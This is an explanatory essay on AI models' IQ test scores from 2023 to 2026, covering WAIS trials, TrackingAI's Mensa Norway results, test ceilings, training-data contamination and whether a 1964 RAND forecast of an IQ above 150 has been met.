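Eka Roivainen, an assessment psychologist at Oulu University Hospital in Finland, gave ChatGPT five of the six verbal subtests from the third edition of the WAIS: Vocabulary, Similarities, Comprehension, Information and Arithmetic. He copied the exact questions into the chat window (Roivainen, 2023, *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here’s What I Discovered*). He left out Digit Span, in which people repeat strings of numbers, because he thought ChatGPT had nothing like a short-term memory. He also left out the nonverbal subtests because it had no eyes, ears or hands.

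ChatGPT got the maximum score on the Similarities and Information subtests, and Roivainen mentioned no mistakes on the other three. His estimate of 155 is therefore probably at or near the top of the scale. In theory about 1 person in 8,000 scores that high, but the norming sample had only 2,450 people. The norms also dated from 1997. If scores had kept rising at Flynn's rate, the same answers would have earned about 147 on 2023 norms.

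Roivainen pointed out that verbal and overall IQ are closely correlated in people, and took this as a sign that ChatGPT was very intelligent by human standards. A larger trial the next year showed that this correlation did not hold for a language model.

### Words and pictures on the same test

In *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024) gave ten models most of the fourth edition of the WAIS. They turned each question into a written prompt and showed the picture questions to the six models that could take images. Two clinical psychologists scored the answers using the norms for people aged 25 to 29.

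On verbal comprehension, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 145. On working memory, four models scored 150. On perceptual reasoning, the part with pictures, the six models scored between 50 and 81. All six got 1 point out of 19 in Picture Completion, where the test-taker has to spot what is missing from a picture. Each model's verbal score was at least 64 points above its perceptual score. Only about 0.2% of the norming sample had a gap that large.

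The researchers could not calculate a full-scale IQ because they found no faithful way to give the processing-speed subtests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 108 points on the eight subtests that counted towards its three scores. Full marks on the two missing subtests would have added 38, making 146, or 14.6 per subtest. With typical correlations between subtests, that gives an upper limit of roughly 130 for its overall IQ. In 2024, therefore, a verbal score near 150 was a poor guide to a model's score on the whole test.

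The trial also casts some doubt on the figure of 155. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT in early 2023, scored 143 on verbal comprehension. It scored 13 out of 19 on Similarities, where Roivainen had reported the maximum. The results don't directly contradict each other, because the test editions differ and Roivainen did not say which version of ChatGPT he used. But one psychologist's estimate from a single sitting could easily be several points too high.

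### The Mensa Norway puzzles

Most later scores come from Maxim Lott, an American journalist who runs the website TrackingAI. Every week he gives more than 30 models an online test from the Norwegian branch of Mensa, a society for people with very high IQs, according to *门萨智商测试被AI考爆了！151满分登顶，99.97%人类被碾压* (2026), an article on the Chinese site NetEase (网易). Some models get the puzzles as images and others as descriptions in words. TrackingAI ranks the models by their average score over the last seven attempts.

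Mensa Norway's *IQ Test* has 35 visual puzzles and a time limit of 25 minutes. Each puzzle is a grid with one empty box, and the test-taker chooses one of six shapes to fill it. Random guessing would get about six right. In early 2024 some models did no better than that, even when given descriptions of the puzzles, and Lott converted their score to an IQ of 64. Claude 3 did best, scoring just above the human average. Scores jumped in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1, which worked through a problem in steps before answering.

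Lott also has a second test, whose questions are unpublished. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reported that o3, released in April 2025, scored 20 points lower on it than on the public test. Scores on the public test kept rising, and Analytics Vidhya's *IQ of AI* listed GPT-5.2 Pro at 147. In April 2026, Coinlive (2026), a cryptocurrency site, gave GPT-5.4 Pro's score as exactly 150, and Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* (2026) gave 145 for the version that took image input. In July, according to *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site ETtoday, versions of GPT-5.6 became the first models to pass 130 on the unpublished test.

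In the newest results, from September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both solved all 35 Mensa puzzles on each of seven consecutive attempts. TrackingAI converts a perfect score to an IQ of 151.

| Date | Model | Test | Diagrams | Score | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | ChatGPT | WAIS, third edition: five verbal subtests | None | 155 | Probably about 155 |
| Early 2024 | Claude 3 | Mensa Norway | In words | Just over 100 | 151* |
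| September 2024 | o1 | Mensa Norway | Probably in words | Over 120 | 151* |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | WAIS, fourth edition: verbal comprehension | None | 145 | 150 |
| October 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo and three others | Same: working memory | None | 150 | 150 |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Same: perceptual reasoning | Images | 81 | 150 |
| April 2025 | o3 | Mensa Norway | Probably in words | 136 | 151* |
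| April 2025 | o3 | Lott's unpublished test | Probably in words | 116 | At least 136 |
| Around the end of 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Mensa Norway | Probably in words | 147 | 151* |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Mensa Norway | Probably in words | 150 | 151* |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Mensa Norway | Images | 145 | 151* |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Lott's unpublished test | Images, with the same score in words | 136 | At least 136 |
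| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Mensa Norway | Probably in words | 151 | 151* |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Mensa Norway | Images | 151 | 151* |

\* On TrackingAI's conversion. For people, the test stops at 145.

### A perfect paper on a test that stops at 145

The highest IQ score on the Mensa Norway test is 145, so no result on it could satisfy a forecast of a score above 150. A perfect score would indicate an IQ of 145 or higher, but it would not distinguish 146 from 180.

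Lott extends the human scale beyond its top score of 145. His conversion gives 148 for 34 right answers and 151 for 35, so a score above 150 requires answering all 35 questions correctly. The same spacing would put 33 right answers at 145, so the last two steps of three points each are an extrapolation. If each step were 2.5 points, the same 35 right answers would score exactly 150 and miss the target.

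The averaging also leaves little room for error. At three points per question, three wrong answers among the 245 given over seven attempts would have lowered the average to 149.7.

The working memory score in the 2024 trial has the same defect. It combines Digit Span and Arithmetic, and GPT-4 Turbo got the top mark of 19 on both, which gave it the highest possible score, 150.

*What AI scores while we can still keep score*, a LessWrong post, avoids the ceilings of IQ tests by counting how many people can match a machine. About 1 American in 600 qualifies for a well-known mathematics exam that o1 could pass in 2024, and the post converts that rarity to an IQ of 144. It converts a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which two Chinese AI systems achieved in 2026, to 177. These figures show how far AI has gone beyond most people in mathematics, but they can't fulfil the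 RAND item, because a mathematics contest is not a standard IQ test. The method also assumes that people who never trained for the Olympiad could not have done well in it.

### Familiar questions

Anyone can take the Mensa Norway test online, so its puzzles and answers may well be in the models' training data. The 网易 article, for instance, includes puzzle 33 and its answer. Only two models had solved that puzzle, and later models may have learned the answer from the article.

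The unpublished test is the best available check on this. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 145 on the Mensa puzzles and 136 on the unpublished questions, a gap of 9 points, compared with 20 for o3 the year before. Contamination could produce such gaps, but so could a difference in how the two tests convert right answers into IQs. Even the unpublished questions may not be perfectly safe from contamination, since Lott presumably has to send them to the companies' servers whenever he tests a model.

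Memorised answers are unlikely to explain most of the rise. The best score on the unpublished test rose from 116 to 136 in about fifteen months, and *IQ Progression of Large Language Models* (Jaš, 2025) had already found a pronounced upward trend on both tests. The models also did worse as the Mensa puzzles got harder. Almost all of them solved the first ten, but only five models solved the last one. A model that had memorised the answers would do as well on the hard puzzles as on the easy ones.

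The objection matters to the 1964 forecast only on the strict reading. On that reading it is decisive for now, because the highest reported score on unpublished questions is 136 and the forecast requires a score above 150.

### Diagrams and easy visual tasks

The 2024 scores were open to a serious objection because people had described the puzzles in words, but this objection is now much weaker for grid puzzles. In April 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro apparently scored 5 points lower with images than with descriptions. By July, GPT-5.6 scored the same with either on the unpublished test, and in September GPT-6 Astra got its perfect scores from the images.

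Models still have trouble with other kinds of picture. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, revealed consistent weaknesses in current models. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, found something similar with 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of each question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text.

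Scores on Humanity's First Exam can't be used to raise or lower an estimate of a model's IQ, because the exam is not an IQ test and has no human norms. Its final version also has no questions in the category for analogies, the one closest to Mensa's puzzles. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had got wrong, so 86% is not a model's success rate on simple tasks in general.

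It does give a reason not to assume that a model with a perfect Mensa score would do equally well on a different test. Psychologists can usually assume that a person who solves the hardest items will also solve the easy ones, but that assumption is much less safe for a model. If a model had a 97% chance of getting each Mensa puzzle right, and its mistakes were independent, it would get a perfect score about 34% of the time and seven in a row less than once in a thousand tries. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both got seven perfect scores in a row, so they must be much more reliable on these 35 puzzles than the best models are on Kelly and colleagues' questions. Either they are unusually good at this type of puzzle or they already know these particular ones.

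### Norms based on people

Some critics reject the idea of giving a machine an IQ. Warne (2025) argued in *ChatGPT’s IQ* that ChatGPT does not have one, because the tests measure human reasoning and a language model predicts sequences of words. Warne is chief scientist at a company that sells IQ tests. In *Debunking LLM "IQ Test" Results* (2023), a former clinical psychologist argued more specifically against Roivainen that the questions rest on assumptions about working memory and previous exposure that don't apply to AI. Digit Span, for example, is hard for people because they hear the digits once and have to remember them. A model still has the digits in its prompt, and even GPT-3.5 Turbo got the top mark in the 2024 trial.

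Psychologists and computer scientists had argued about this before capable language models existed. In 2011 Douglas Detterman, then editor of the journal *Intelligence*, challenged the makers of Watson, an IBM system that had just won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, to have it take a real intelligence test. He thought that winning a quiz was weak evidence of general intelligence, and that a varied set of tests would provide better evidence.

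Dowe and Hernández-Orallo agreed in their 2012 reply that IQ tests were better than quizzes or chess for this purpose. But they doubted that Detterman's challenge would separate intelligent machines from specialised ones, because the 2003 trial had shown that simple programs could already pass some IQ tests. They also argued that some assumptions behind the tests hold only for people, such as the assumption that someone good at number series also has ordinary common sense. They wanted tests that would apply to both people and machines, with a mathematical definition of what was being measured.

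The results since 2023 support much of their argument. A model with a verbal score of 145 and a perceptual score of 81 has a profile that hardly anyone has, so a single IQ would describe it badly. Roivainen similarly concluded that IQ tests miss some aspects of intelligence, because ChatGPT scored 155 in his trial but could not give the first name of the father of Sebastian's children.

These are good reasons not to infer human-like intelligence from a high score, but they have little bearing on whether the RAND forecast came true. Gordon and Helmer asked only that the machine respond to the questions, not that it reason as people do. Although IQ scores are based on human norms, a score above 150 can still mean that the model gave answers that would earn a person more than 150, which is probably what the panel meant.

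### Which readings the scores meet

Roivainen's result from March 2023 is the earliest known to meet the lenient reading, which accepts older norms and the verbal part of a recognised test. The public could already use ChatGPT by then. However, he estimated the score from only five of the six subtests. Leaving out Digit Span probably made little difference, because the task is easy for models, but the lower verbal scores in the 2024 trial are a reason for caution.

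GPT-6 Astra's result from September 2026 comes closest to the middle reading. The model saw the diagrams as images, took the whole test and kept up its score over seven attempts. But the middle reading also requires a standard test with current norms. Mensa Norway's *IQ testing* offers an authorised test for people over 16 and describes the online version as similar and suitable for practice. The online test uses a single type of puzzle with almost no text, whereas the forecast describes questions in English. Above all, its human scale ends at 145. Someone who regards the online test as standard and trusts Lott's extrapolation could conclude that the forecast was fulfilled in September 2026, but both steps are doubtful.

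No known result meets the strict reading, which requires full scores above 150 on several standard tests with unfamiliar questions. The middle reading would be much easier to check. A psychologist could give a current model the 2024 WAIS subtests that can be put on a page, show it the pictures as images, and score the answers against the norms for young adults.
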